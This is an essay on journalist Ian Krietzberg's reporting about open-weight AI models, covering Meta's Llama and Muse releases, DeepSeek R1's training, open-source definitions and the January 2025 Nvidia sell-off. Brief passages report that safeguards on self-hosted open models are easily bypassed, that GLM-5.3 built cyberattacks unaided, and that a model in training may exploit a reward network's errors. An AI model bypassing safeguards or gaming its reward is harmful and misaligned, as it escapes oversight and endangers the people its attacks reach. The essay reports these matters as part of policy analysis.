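# Ian Krietzberg on open-weight AI models: Meta's Llama and the DeepSeek shock

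## Krietzberg's newsletter and the dispute over open AI models

Ian Krietzberg is a technology journalist who writes about the business and science of artificial intelligence. Until May 2025 he edited The Deep View, a daily email newsletter on AI, where he followed a dispute over whether companies should publish their AI models for anyone to download or keep them on their own machines and sell access. He covered the Llama models from Meta, the owner of Facebook, and the argument over American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. He also covered the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 and the fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's shares that followed.

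Krietzberg edited his student newspaper at the College of New Jersey and wrote for CNBC and the local-news site Patch before joining TheStreet, a financial news site, in April 2023. There he covered AI companies, safety, regulation and ethics, along with Elon Musk's businesses, according to Talking Biz News' *TheStreet tech reporter Krietzberg departs for new opportunity*. He then edited the newsletter The Deep View and hosted its podcast. His career page lists both roles as ending in May 2025, so DeepSeek's rise came during his last months there. That July, Roush (2025) reported in *Puck hires Krietzberg to cover artificial intelligence* that he would write a twice-weekly AI newsletter, The Hidden Layer, for Puck, an outlet that covers Wall Street, Washington, Silicon Valley and Hollywood.

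In *Krietzberg on approaching the AI beat with skepticism* (Roush, 2026), Krietzberg describes his method, which comes down to one question: "Do we have evidence to support these claims?" He relies on academics to help answer it. He also refuses to let AI tools summarise documents for him, because he distrusts anything that comes between him and a primary source.

### The form of an edition

Krietzberg is the listed author of the weekday editions from late January and early February 2025 in The Deep View's archive, while weekend posts are listed under the newsletter's own name. He opened the weekday editions with a signed greeting and a list of the day's items, usually four. The items ran among advertisements, links to other outlets' stories and a readers' poll. In many items, he states the event under the label "The news" and then, under "The details," relays an account of it from a company,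 an agency or a research paper, often in bullet points. He closes with a few unlabeled paragraphs of his own opinion.

The missing label makes it harder to attribute views to Krietzberg, because much of the reported part paraphrases other people's claims, which he may not have believed. His article *EU wades into open source as AI Act enters into force*, published on 4 February 2025, covered OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build language models. He took the promise of "fully open" models from the EU's statement, but the judgement that such a small project might still matter was his own.

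Interviews make it even harder to tell Krietzberg's views from those of his sources. In *Exclusive interview*, the edition of 30 January 2025, he talked to the founders of Oumi, a start-up with a platform for building open models. He begins one paragraph with the founders' view that open AI is safer than the alternative, then writes, without attribution or quotation marks, that open AI neutralises the dangers of a race between laboratories. He was most likely still paraphrasing the founders, but a hasty reader could easily quote the second claim as Krietzberg's own view.

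### How a model works

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that calculates with them. Developers set the weights by training the model. During training, the program works through enormous quantities of text and predicts what comes next, and after each batch of predictions an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the next predictions slightly better. Much of what a model has learned is stored in its weights, according to a 2026 Scientific American article on Chinese models. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model.

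Running a finished model to answer a request is called inference. Training may be very expensive, but a developer pays for it once per version, while somebody pays for inference on every request. Inference is usually priced by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI charged $2 per million tokens customers sent to its Kimi K3.1 Pro and $10 per million it produced in reply, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who keeps a log of Chinese releases.

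Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. This helps with mathematics and programming, but the steps use extra tokens. In his 4 February edition, Krietzberg cited the researcher Sasha Luccioni's point that efficient training had not made DeepSeek's model efficient to use, because its chains of reasoning lengthened inference.

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a finished model and trains another, usually smaller, model on the answers. The developer needs permission to send the first model questions but doesn't need its weights, so a rival may still copy some of a model's abilities when its weights are secret. Willison quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who thinks distillation is nearly impossible to stop and proposes that US law forbid companies from banning it in their terms of service.

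### What "open" covers

In an open-weight release, a company posts a model's weights for download, normally with the code needed to run them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, nearly all of them weights) and takes up 1.56 terabytes, far too much for a home computer. The following month, Alibaba released a model with 27 billion parameters, which Willison considered a good size for a well-equipped laptop. Users who download either model can run it in private and adapt it with further training, but they usually do not get a full account of the text used to train it.

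The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024 that requires more than releasing a model's weights. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and what the definition calls "data information". This means describing all the training data, explaining how staff selected, labelled and filtered it, and listing where others can obtain whatever is public or for sale. A skilled person should be able to build a substantially equivalent system from the description. The developer does not have to publish every training text, since some may be private or under copyright, but the description must cover even the data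 that nobody can share.

Few well-known releases come close to meeting the Initiative's definition. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe the definition requires. A fuller release is possible, and Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code. Licences are another obstacle. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires any business that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. This fails the definition's requirement that people can use a model without asking permission, though Moonshot, to its credit, calls the model "open weight" and doesn't claim it is open source. Other companies have used the terms more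 loosely. Meta promoted Llama as open source although, as Fortune (2024) noted, it did not meet the Initiative's definition, a practice critics call open-washing.

In January 2025, Krietzberg used "fully open" to mean that a model's training data, code and weights were all public. His standard for data was stricter than the Initiative's, which accepted a thorough description of data that a developer could not lawfully share.

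### The arguments for and against open weights

The simplest argument for open weights is price. Anyone may host an open model, so its developer cannot charge whatever it likes for access, and users with suitable machines need not pay the developer at all. Mozilla ranked the best open model of September 2026 only slightly behind the closed leader on a general index of ability, at 60% of the price. Its survey of developers, conducted with the research firm SlashData, found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. (The shares for open only, closed only and both add up to 100%, so the survey leaves out developers who use no models.) Mozilla advocates openness, but it also published less flattering results. Projects with open models reached production, meaning real use by customers or staff, 12 percentage points less often, and the most common complaint was the cost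 of infrastructure and computing power.

Openness also lets outsiders examine a model without its owner's permission, using a fixed copy that the owner cannot quietly alter. The 2026 essay *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, published by the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that this exposure makes the technology safer in the end. The argument is weaker when a developer releases only the weights. Researchers can then probe how the model behaves and look for flaws inside it, but they cannot easily find out whether its training data included the questions in a public test.

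If only a handful of companies hold the strongest models, those companies decide who may use them and on what terms, and governments that license the companies gain a share of the control. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes this case against tight restrictions. It also warns that trying to keep strong models from bad actors may draw money and attention away from repairing the vulnerable systems those actors would attack.

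Opponents of open weights first point out that a release cannot be undone once thousands of people have copied the weights. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can patch a dangerous flaw, block an abusive customer or switch the model off. The safeguards that developers train into a model to make it refuse certain requests are also fragile once other people hold the weights. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, noted in its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that users who host such a model themselves can get round its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist trick questions well.

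GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, made this worry more concrete. In tests at Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software flaws without human help, as they reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Anthropic had first reported this ability in one of its own models only five months earlier. Simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in most attempts but failed against Claude's. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, though its researchers acknowledge that defenders can use the same abilities. Even some opponents of restriction now take the risk more seriously. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that the prospect of an open model with such skills was more serious than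 earlier alarms, which had rested on hypothetical risks.

Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which concluded that the episode lent credibility to both sides of the dispute over open models. The delay gives defenders some warning, but once it ends, the objection that released weights can't be recalled applies in full.

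The last objection is that publishing a model's weights gives them to every competitor at home and abroad. American officials worry about what China's firms or armed forces might do with American weights. Good Chinese models that anyone may download now also threaten the income of American companies that sell access to theirs. In July 2026 Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, relayed an Axios report that leading laboratories or their allies lobby the Trump administration every few months to ban open-weight models. The report rests on one anonymous source, but it is still a reason to ask how much of the warning concerns safety when a laboratory with closed models warns about open ones.

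### Where Krietzberg stood

The 30 January edition opens with Krietzberg's opinion and then turns to the company, reversing the newsletter's usual order. He begins by noting that the internet grew up on software whose code anyone could read and improve, and complains that generative AI has abandoned this principle. He argues that researchers have to rely on assumptions about what a closed model can do and how much energy it uses, because they cannot verify either. He also objects that improvement depends on a few large developers with a financial interest in keeping their systems private, when a wider community might have contributed. He calls Meta's models "at best, open weights". He does not consider R1 fully open either, because DeepSeek kept back the training data and source code, though it released enough for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to begin building an open replica.

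Most of the views that follow are those of Oumi's founders. Manos Koukoumidis, the chief executive, said that academics could not do research by sending questions to a "black box", and that power would be extremely concentrated if one company controlled AI. Oussama Elachqar, a co-founder, argued that American innovation would suffer if the US became less open than China. Krietzberg called that remark prescient, since they had spoken a few days before the excitement over DeepSeek, but he came no closer to endorsing it.

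Krietzberg's own case is strongest on verification. He wrote that nobody had independently confirmed the abilities of either R1 or OpenAI's closed model o3. But he did not hold the people he interviewed to the same standard. He reported the founders' claim that open AI is safer without evidence or a critic's response, and gave the opposing case half a sentence about "geopolitical concerns". Elsewhere in the same edition, he summarised the first International AI Safety Report, which lists cyberattacks and fraud among the malicious uses of AI, but he did not connect it to who should be able to download a model. The omission was easier to defend in January 2025, when the danger was largely a forecast, than it would be after GLM-5.3.

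Five days later Krietzberg wrote about OpenEuroLLM, a project in which twenty research institutions and companies, coordinated by Charles University in Prague, were to build a family of multilingual models. Its budget was about $38 million, which reportedly did not cover computing power. Krietzberg called the sum "almost laughably small" beside American spending but argued that the project might still succeed, because its members could start from existing open models. If they produced a decent model cheaply, he wrote, Europe would have shown that AI did not need American budgets and that Europe did not need the big American technology companies. He hedged ("We'll see how it plays out") but made his sympathies clear, calling the project "another feather in the open-source cap".

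The first half of that argument is weak. A model built on someone else's weights is cheap because someone else paid to train them, so its price would be poor evidence of what it costs to train a model from scratch. The second half is stronger, even if the borrowed weights came from Meta. Krietzberg complained that Meta and others had delayed or withheld their AI products in Europe to gain leverage over its regulators. Meta could refuse to release its next model there, but it could not delete the copies of the last one that Europeans had already downloaded.

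## Meta's Llama releases, from Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 and after

In January 2025, Krietzberg called Meta's models "at best, open weights", a phrase he had quoted six months earlier. On 23 July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, a family of language models, and described it as the first open-source AI to match the best closed models. The next morning, The Deep View published Krietzberg's *Meta releases its biggest generative AI model ever*.

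### The Llama 3.1 edition

Krietzberg reported that the largest version had 405 billion parameters and that Meta trained it on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Meta tested it on 150 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and judged it "competitive" with OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Krietzberg attributed these results to Meta, and at least one early reviewer disagreed with them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, thought the model was probably the best open-weight model of its size but not as good as GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet.

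Meta did not disclose the training cost. Krietzberg put it in the hundreds of millions of dollars "based on the cost of chips alone", but that estimate counts the full price of chips that Meta could reuse for other models. Meta's model card, the technical summary it published with the weights, lists about 31 million chip-hours of training for the largest version. At a rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that is roughly $60 million to $90 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

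He also reported Meta's estimate that training the whole family emitted 11,390 tons of carbon dioxide, and quoted Sasha Luccioni as saying this was "orders of magnitude" more than earlier models. It was 114 times her figure for BLOOM, an open model from 2022, but only 21 times her figure for Llama 2. Meta based its estimate on the local power grids. Krietzberg left out the model card's statement that the total falls to zero if one counts the renewable energy Meta buys to match its use.

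He gave his own opinion only on Meta's use of the word "open". He counted more than 40 uses of "open source" in Meta's blog post and an accompanying letter from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. But he wrote that details of the training data and code "remain elusive" and that the models appeared to be no more than open-weight. He asked Meta about this and got no reply.

### How the open-washing study grades a model

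Krietzberg took much of this argument from *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, two language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands. (He dated the paper to March 2024, but it discusses Llama 3, which came out in April, and the conference that published it met in June.) They argue that openness has many parts and comes in degrees, so they divide it into fourteen items and grade each separately.

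Five items cover what the developer has released: the source code, the data and weights of the base model, and the data and weights from a later stage of training that teaches the model to follow instructions. Six cover documentation, including a peer-reviewed paper and a data sheet describing the training texts. The other three are the licence, whether users can install the model as a standard software package, and whether they can reach it through a programming interface. A model earns one point for each open item, half a point for a partly open one and nothing for a closed one.

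Liesenfeld and Dingemanse demonstrate the method by comparing Llama 2 with BloomZ, a chat model from a research collaboration called BigScience. BigScience published BloomZ's training code and documented its data in detail. Meta published only the scripts for running Llama 2, and described the training text as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". It withheld more than a million human comparisons of answers that it had used to tune the model, and released the weights only to people who filled in a consent form. The researchers found Llama 3 no more open than Llama 2, and placed Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral in the lower part of their ranking of forty text models.

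The totals need some care because all fourteen items count equally. A model loses as many points for lacking an installable package as for hiding its training data, though the data matters far more to anyone studying the model. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse acknowledge that other weightings are possible. The individual grades are more useful than the total, and Llama's grade on data is hard to dispute however the items are weighted.

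They had not graded Llama 3.1, so Krietzberg was extending their finding himself. He was right about the data but less fair in repeating their complaint about "release by blog post", in which a company publishes tables of benchmark scores instead of a scientific account. Meta released a technical paper of about ninety pages with Llama 3.1, which covers the model's design, its training and the hardware failures during training. It explains how Meta filtered and mixed the training text but does not identify the sources. Krietzberg did not mention the paper, though it would probably have earned Llama 3.1 a better score for documentation than its predecessors.

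Companies may have a legal motive for claiming the open-source label. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse point out that the European Union's AI Act, then close to its final form, excused open-source models from some of its documentation requirements. The motive was weaker for the largest models because, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, the exemption does not cover the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the largest Llama 3.1 took nearly four times as many.

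Users seem less troubled by the "open source" label than researchers are. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models on their own machines. Its members knew that most "open" releases lacked training data or had restrictive licences, and they argued about it, but they cared more about what they could do with a model. The study concludes that partly open releases can still help people build things. That doesn't make Meta's use of the term accurate, but Krietzberg's edition dwelt on the label and gave readers little idea why anyone would want the weights.

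### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Zuckerberg's letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, compares Llama to Linux, the free operating system that displaced the closed versions of Unix. He argues that developers want to adapt a model to their needs, run it without sending confidential data to a supplier, and keep using it whatever the supplier later decides. He says that running the largest Llama 3.1 costs about half as much as using GPT-4o. He is also frank about Meta's own interest. Apple's rules had long constrained Facebook's apps, and he did not want a rival to control AI in the same way. Meta could also afford to give models away because its business did not depend on selling access to them.

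Zuckerberg also writes that open source will ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies", and he expects open models to be safer because more people can examine them. The Linux news site LWN quoted the passage about power in *Zuckerberg: Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). It considered Llama's open-source status debatable but granted that Llama was more open than many rivals.

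Most of the practical case for open weights doesn't depend on the training data. A hospital that wants to keep its patients' records on its own machines needs the weights and a licence to use them, but not a list of the web pages Meta collected. The comparison with Linux is weaker, because programmers can read Linux's source code, correct it and build the next version without asking whoever wrote the last one. Llama's users could adjust the weights with further training, but they could not rebuild the model from scratch or make its successor. The blog post *Contra Zuckerberg on ‘Open Source AI’* raises much the same objection, that withholding the source undercuts the benefits Zuckerberg promises.

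The safety argument is also somewhat weaker, as it is for any model released without its training data. So is the argument about power, because developers who built on Llama no longer depended on OpenAI but still needed Meta to keep publishing new models. Krietzberg gave the argument about power one sentence, and quoted the letter only for Zuckerberg's assurance that Meta tests its models for harm before release.

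### Marcus and the "wall"

Krietzberg quoted at some length one outside assessment of Llama 3.1, from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of deep learning (the training of large neural networks, on which all these models depend). Marcus called the release "huge" because it threatened OpenAI's business, but he also noted that the model, despite its size and cost, was not much better than others at GPT-4's level. Deep learning seemed to him to be "hitting a wall, pending some kind of new breakthrough".

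The observation was reasonable in July 2024, when the best models of several companies were close to the level GPT-4 had reached sixteen months before, but the inference was poor. A company that is catching up has to match the leaders before it can pass them, so the fact that Meta had reached GPT-4's level was little evidence about how much further the leaders could go. In September 2024 OpenAI went further with o1, a reasoning model that did far better than GPT-4o at mathematics and programming. By 2026 even the open-weight GLM-5.3 could devise cyberattacks unaided.

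Reasoning models are still neural networks, and developers make them by giving language models more training of a different kind. So although Marcus could call them the breakthrough he had allowed for, at most the method of enlarging the model and its training text had hit a wall. Marcus had also published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, which should have made a reporter wary of the phrase. Krietzberg repeated the phrase without comment or a second opinion.

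### The Llama 4 edition

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April 2025. Krietzberg began *Meta developed new techniques to train Llama 4. The difference is minimal*, published the following Tuesday, by warning that nobody had independently verified Meta's claims. He called open weights "a far cry from open-source" but added, more generously than in 2024, that they made Llama much more accessible than OpenAI's models.

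One of the new techniques was distillation. Meta used Behemoth, an unreleased model with two trillion parameters, to help train Scout and Maverick. Another was mixture of experts, a design that divides much of a model into separate blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for any one token, so it needs much less calculation than its size suggests, although the computer must still hold all 400 billion in memory.

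Meta also changed the layers that relate one part of a text to another, and said this let a model handle 10 million tokens at once. Andriy Burkov, who writes books on machine learning, told readers not to believe it, because Meta had trained the models on passages of at most 256,000 tokens and he expected poor answers beyond that length. Krietzberg again asked Meta for comment and got no reply.

He based his verdict on Meta's own charts, which showed the new models only slightly outperforming their equivalents, and on a comparison with the previous year's Llama 3. The 70-billion-parameter version had scored 82 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and Maverick scored 84.6. He thought this gain was too small for "a very high cost". Burkov went further and said that "model and data size scaling are over".

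The comparison has several problems. Krietzberg himself calls benchmarks "practically useless" in the same item. The two scores also appear to come from different exams, since Meta gave 84.6 as the score for a multilingual version of MMLU. Models were already scoring so well on MMLU that they had little room to improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores rose from 49% for the largest Llama 3.1 to 69.8% for Maverick, according to Meta's model card.

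Krietzberg's view of Llama 4's computing demands and emissions is also doubtful. Maverick uses about a quarter as many parameters per token as the Llama 3 model he compared it with, so a similar score would still have been a gain in efficiency. By his own figures, training Scout and Maverick produced 2,000 tons of carbon dioxide, less than a fifth of the total for Llama 3.1. He rightly noted that this left out Behemoth, whose emissions Meta did not publish.

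"Minimal" understated the progress since Llama 3, but he was right that neither model was a reasoning model, at a time when most of Meta's rivals had one. Someone at Meta later told Big Technology, a technology newsletter, that the company had fallen behind on both reasoning and mixture of experts by then, and called Llama 4 "a pretty public disappointment".

The edition does not mention the dispute that most damaged Llama 4's reputation. The website LMArena ranks models by having visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Meta's announcement cited a score of 1417 for Maverick, which put it second. But Meta had entered an "experimental chat version", which its small print described as optimised for conversation, and had released a different one. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and changed its rules. The version that people could download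 came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

LMArena published its statement only hours before Krietzberg's edition came out, so he had some excuse for missing it, but the small print had been public since Saturday. The case would have been a far better example of an untrustworthy benchmark than anything in his article. It also supported his older argument for open models, because outsiders could download the released Maverick and see that it behaved differently from the version that had won the votes.

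### Meta's policy since Llama 4

Less than four months later, Zuckerberg published a memo on "personal superintelligence", his term for very capable AI that serves individuals. Nolan (2025) noticed a new reservation in the memo and reported it in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Krietzberg had moved to Puck by then and very likely wrote about the memo. Krietzberg (2025) told his followers on the social network Bluesky that his 31 July issue covered superintelligence, and its headline included the words "Zuck in Translation".

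That December, Krietzberg's old newsletter, The Deep View, took up the subject in *Meta’s open-source era may be over*. The byline lists Nat Rubio-Licht, Jack Kubinec, Jason Hiner and Faris Kojok, but not Krietzberg. They relayed reports that Meta might keep its next model closed, and that some at Meta were angry because DeepSeek had used parts of Llama's design in R1. Meta itself was reportedly using Alibaba's open Qwen model to help train the new one.

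Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing its weights. At first, only selected partners could use the model, through a private preview, which made it even less accessible than rivals' paid models, as Fortune (2026) noted. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto* (2026), a blog post, reported that when asked whether there would be more open Llama models, a Meta spokesperson said only that the "current Llama models" would remain available. The post interpreted this as a refusal to commit.

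Meta partly reversed course in August. It released Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, and said it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, as Fortune (2026) reported. Willison welcomed Glimmer's standard open-source licence as better than the "janky" Llama ones. But Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had warned in 2024 that a company could put such a licence on its weights and withhold everything else.

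Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay with the release, repeating his warning about concentrated power. He also defended distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) collected the replies. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI's dangers, noted that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something much smarter. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open source but objected that only Meta would gain if everyone used its models.

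Meta released the promised weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms is the same model. It has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion per token, and runs on two top-end Apple desktop computers. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta calls it "open-weight", the term Krietzberg had thought accurate for Llama. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but not all, use the model for free. In *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, Chen (2026) called the release a reversal, but it was a limited one. Meta had already released Muse Spark 1.3 in September without saying whether it would open that version. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that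 Meta also intends to keep its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

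## DeepSeek R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares, January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January 2025. Krietzberg covered it the next morning, six days before the fall in Nvidia's shares made it famous. The model reportedly angered people at Meta because it used parts of Llama's design.

### The edition of 21 January

In *DeepSeek drops open-sourced reasoning model*, Krietzberg reported DeepSeek's claim that R1 performed as well as OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. DeepSeek had released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) also allowed customers to train other models on R1's answers.

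The headline's "open-sourced" is looser than the standard Krietzberg had applied to Meta six months earlier. He wrote that R1's training data was unclear but drew no conclusion about whether the label fit. A week later he added in brackets that DeepSeek had withheld the data.

Krietzberg summarised R1's scores in programming, mathematics and reasoning as level with o1's or slightly above them. This was accurate for mathematics. In DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for American school students, and o1 scored 79.2%. The programming results were mixed. R1 was ahead on one set of coding problems (65.9% to 63.4%) but well behind on a test of editing code in several languages (53.3% to 61.7%). On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, R1 scored 30.1% and o1 scored 47%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because its staff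 had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China.

Krietzberg warned that nobody had peer-reviewed the paper or validated its results, and that it was unknown how much energy and money had gone into training R1. Doubts about R1's ability soon faded. Within days OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, who had no commercial reason to flatter a rival, congratulated DeepSeek on "an o1-level reasoning model", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*. The journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper that September. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to add details about the kinds of training data and about safety.

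### How DeepSeek trained R1

Krietzberg wrote that R1 was an attempt to improve reasoning by "pure" reinforcement learning, in which a model learns through trial and error, using rewards, without first being trained on worked examples. That description fits R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek released alongside R1.

To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek started with the base version of V3, a language model it had released in December. The training program gave the model a problem, collected a group of attempted answers and scored each one by fixed rules. It checked a mathematical answer against the known solution and ran a piece of code against tests. There was also a reward for setting out the reasoning in the required format. The program then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

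advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model attempts a problem sixteen times, and the four correct answers score 1 while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program adjusts the weights to make answers like the correct ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely, and it limits the size of each change. Because each attempt is compared with the group's average, DeepSeek did not need the second large model that some methods use to estimate how well an attempt should score. It also avoided using a neural network to score the answers, since a model in training may learn to exploit such a network's mistakes.

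R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it began to revisit earlier steps and try other approaches, although nobody had programmed it to. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages.

DeepSeek made R1 to fix these faults. Its researchers first trained V3's base model on thousands of long, readable solutions, then applied reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered the scores. They used the resulting model to generate many more solutions and kept about 600,000 correct ones. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained the base model again on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement learning covered helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning.

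Krietzberg mistakenly credited R1 with R1-Zero's method. He also listed poor readability and language mixing as R1's weaknesses, when they were mainly R1-Zero's, though R1 could still lapse into English or Chinese when a user wrote in another language. The abstract of the paper he quoted explains the difference between the models, so a reporter who insists on primary sources could have avoided this mistake.

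DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to distil R1's reasoning into six smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME. When DeepSeek instead trained a Qwen model of the same size directly with reinforcement learning, it scored only 47%. For people with modest computers, the smaller models may have been the most useful part of the release, and DeepSeek could build them because Alibaba and Meta had published their models' weights.

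### The price comparison

Krietzberg reported that R1 cost $2.19 per million tokens of output, while o1 cost $60 for every 750,000 words. The two quantities are about the same, since a token averages roughly three quarters of an English word, but a reader who didn't know that could not compare the prices. VentureBeat gave both prices per million tokens. Output cost about 27 times as much from o1 as from R1, and the ratio for input ($15 against $0.55) was almost identical. An answer of 10,000 tokens, including reasoning, cost 60 cents from o1 and about 2 cents from R1.

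These prices don't show what either company spent to produce an answer. OpenAI may have been charging a large margin while it had little competition, and DeepSeek may have been selling cheaply to win customers. Two weeks later, Nebius, a company that rents out computing power, advertised R1 in Krietzberg's newsletter at a "super-competitive" $0.80 per million input tokens. That was more than DeepSeek charged, which hints at the second possibility.

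Krietzberg predicted that if R1 gave developers most of what o1 could do for a fraction of the price, OpenAI would either start to lose customers or have to cut its prices. Either would hurt a company that, he wrote, planned to "burn around $200 billion" before making a profit. That figure was wrong by his own earlier account. *Progress & Predictions 2025*, which he had published about two weeks before, gave $200 billion as OpenAI's total planned spending from 2023 to 2030 and $44 billion as its expected losses up to 2028.

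### The sell-off and the edition of 28 January

Over the following weekend more than a million people downloaded DeepSeek's app, which overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's chart. Shares in Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, began to fall before the market opened on Monday 27 January.

Krietzberg, in *Everyone is freaking out over DeepSeek. Here’s why*, reported the next morning that Nvidia had closed down 17%, losing about $600 billion in market value, a Wall Street record. Both figures are correct. He also reported that Broadcom, another chip company, fell 17% and Microsoft fell 2%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, fell 13.3%, not the 14% he gave, according to Financial Times figures relayed in Hot Fudge Daily's *Final Thoughts Friday for 2025-01-31* (2025).

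Krietzberg's figures for the indices were also slightly off. The Nasdaq Composite closed down 3.07%, not 3.3%, and the S&P 500 closed down 1.46%, not 1.4%, according to NBC Connecticut. His statement that all three major indices "fell hard" before the opening was more misleading. He gave the day's losses for two of them but left out the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which ended 0.65% higher. Investors were selling shares in companies tied to AI, and much of the rest of the market was fine.

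Krietzberg reported different readings of the fall. Waseem Alshikh, chief technology officer of Writer, which sells AI models to businesses, thought investors had recognised that the most innovative companies would win, whether or not they owned the most chips. He said that "brute-forcing AI" with chips was no longer viable. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, thought it was a good time to buy Nvidia shares, because a Chinese company might match an American chatbot but not the infrastructure behind American AI. Ives was already optimistic about technology shares, which he had predicted would rise another 25% that year.

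Stacy Rasgon, who covers chipmakers for the research firm Bernstein, had told Yahoo Finance that any computing capacity freed by cheaper models would probably find other uses. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When a resource becomes more efficient to use, people may use more of it in total. But if each token needs a tenth of the computing it used to, demand for computing grows only if customers want more than ten times as many tokens. Jeremy Kahn thought this plausible in Fortune's technology newsletter that day, because high running costs had kept many companies from using AI widely (Nusca, 2025). But he added that Nvidia's lead was smaller in chips for inference, so it might sell more chips and still lose market share.

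Krietzberg's own explanation was closest to Alshikh's, and the two are hard to separate. He began a sentence in his own voice, writing that the market had "finally come around" to the idea that AI development cost too much, and finished it with Alshikh's words. Later he was more guarded, noting that there were "more unknowns here than knowns" and that DeepSeek's real costs were probably much higher than they seemed. Even so, he thought the episode read "like a turning point in the AI race" and treated it as evidence that scaling, the practice of building ever larger models, was not a law.

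Krietzberg said that if Nvidia and the others fell hard and stayed down, or fell further, through the earnings season, "one might argue that the bubble has begun to burst". The large technology companies would report their results over the next few weeks. Early in January, he had predicted that the AI bubble would begin to burst by the end of 2025 and collapse in 2026, with a "very tough go" for Nvidia.

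### Whether DeepSeek caused the fall

Timothy B. Lee doubted that DeepSeek had caused the fall. In *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*, published in his newsletter Understanding AI, he pointed out that DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, and asked why Wall Street would take a week to react to R1. He suspected that someone had tipped off traders about President Trump's plan for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, which Trump announced later on the Monday. The shares did not fall again after the announcement, as though investors already knew about the plan. Lee admitted that he could not prove there had been a tip-off.

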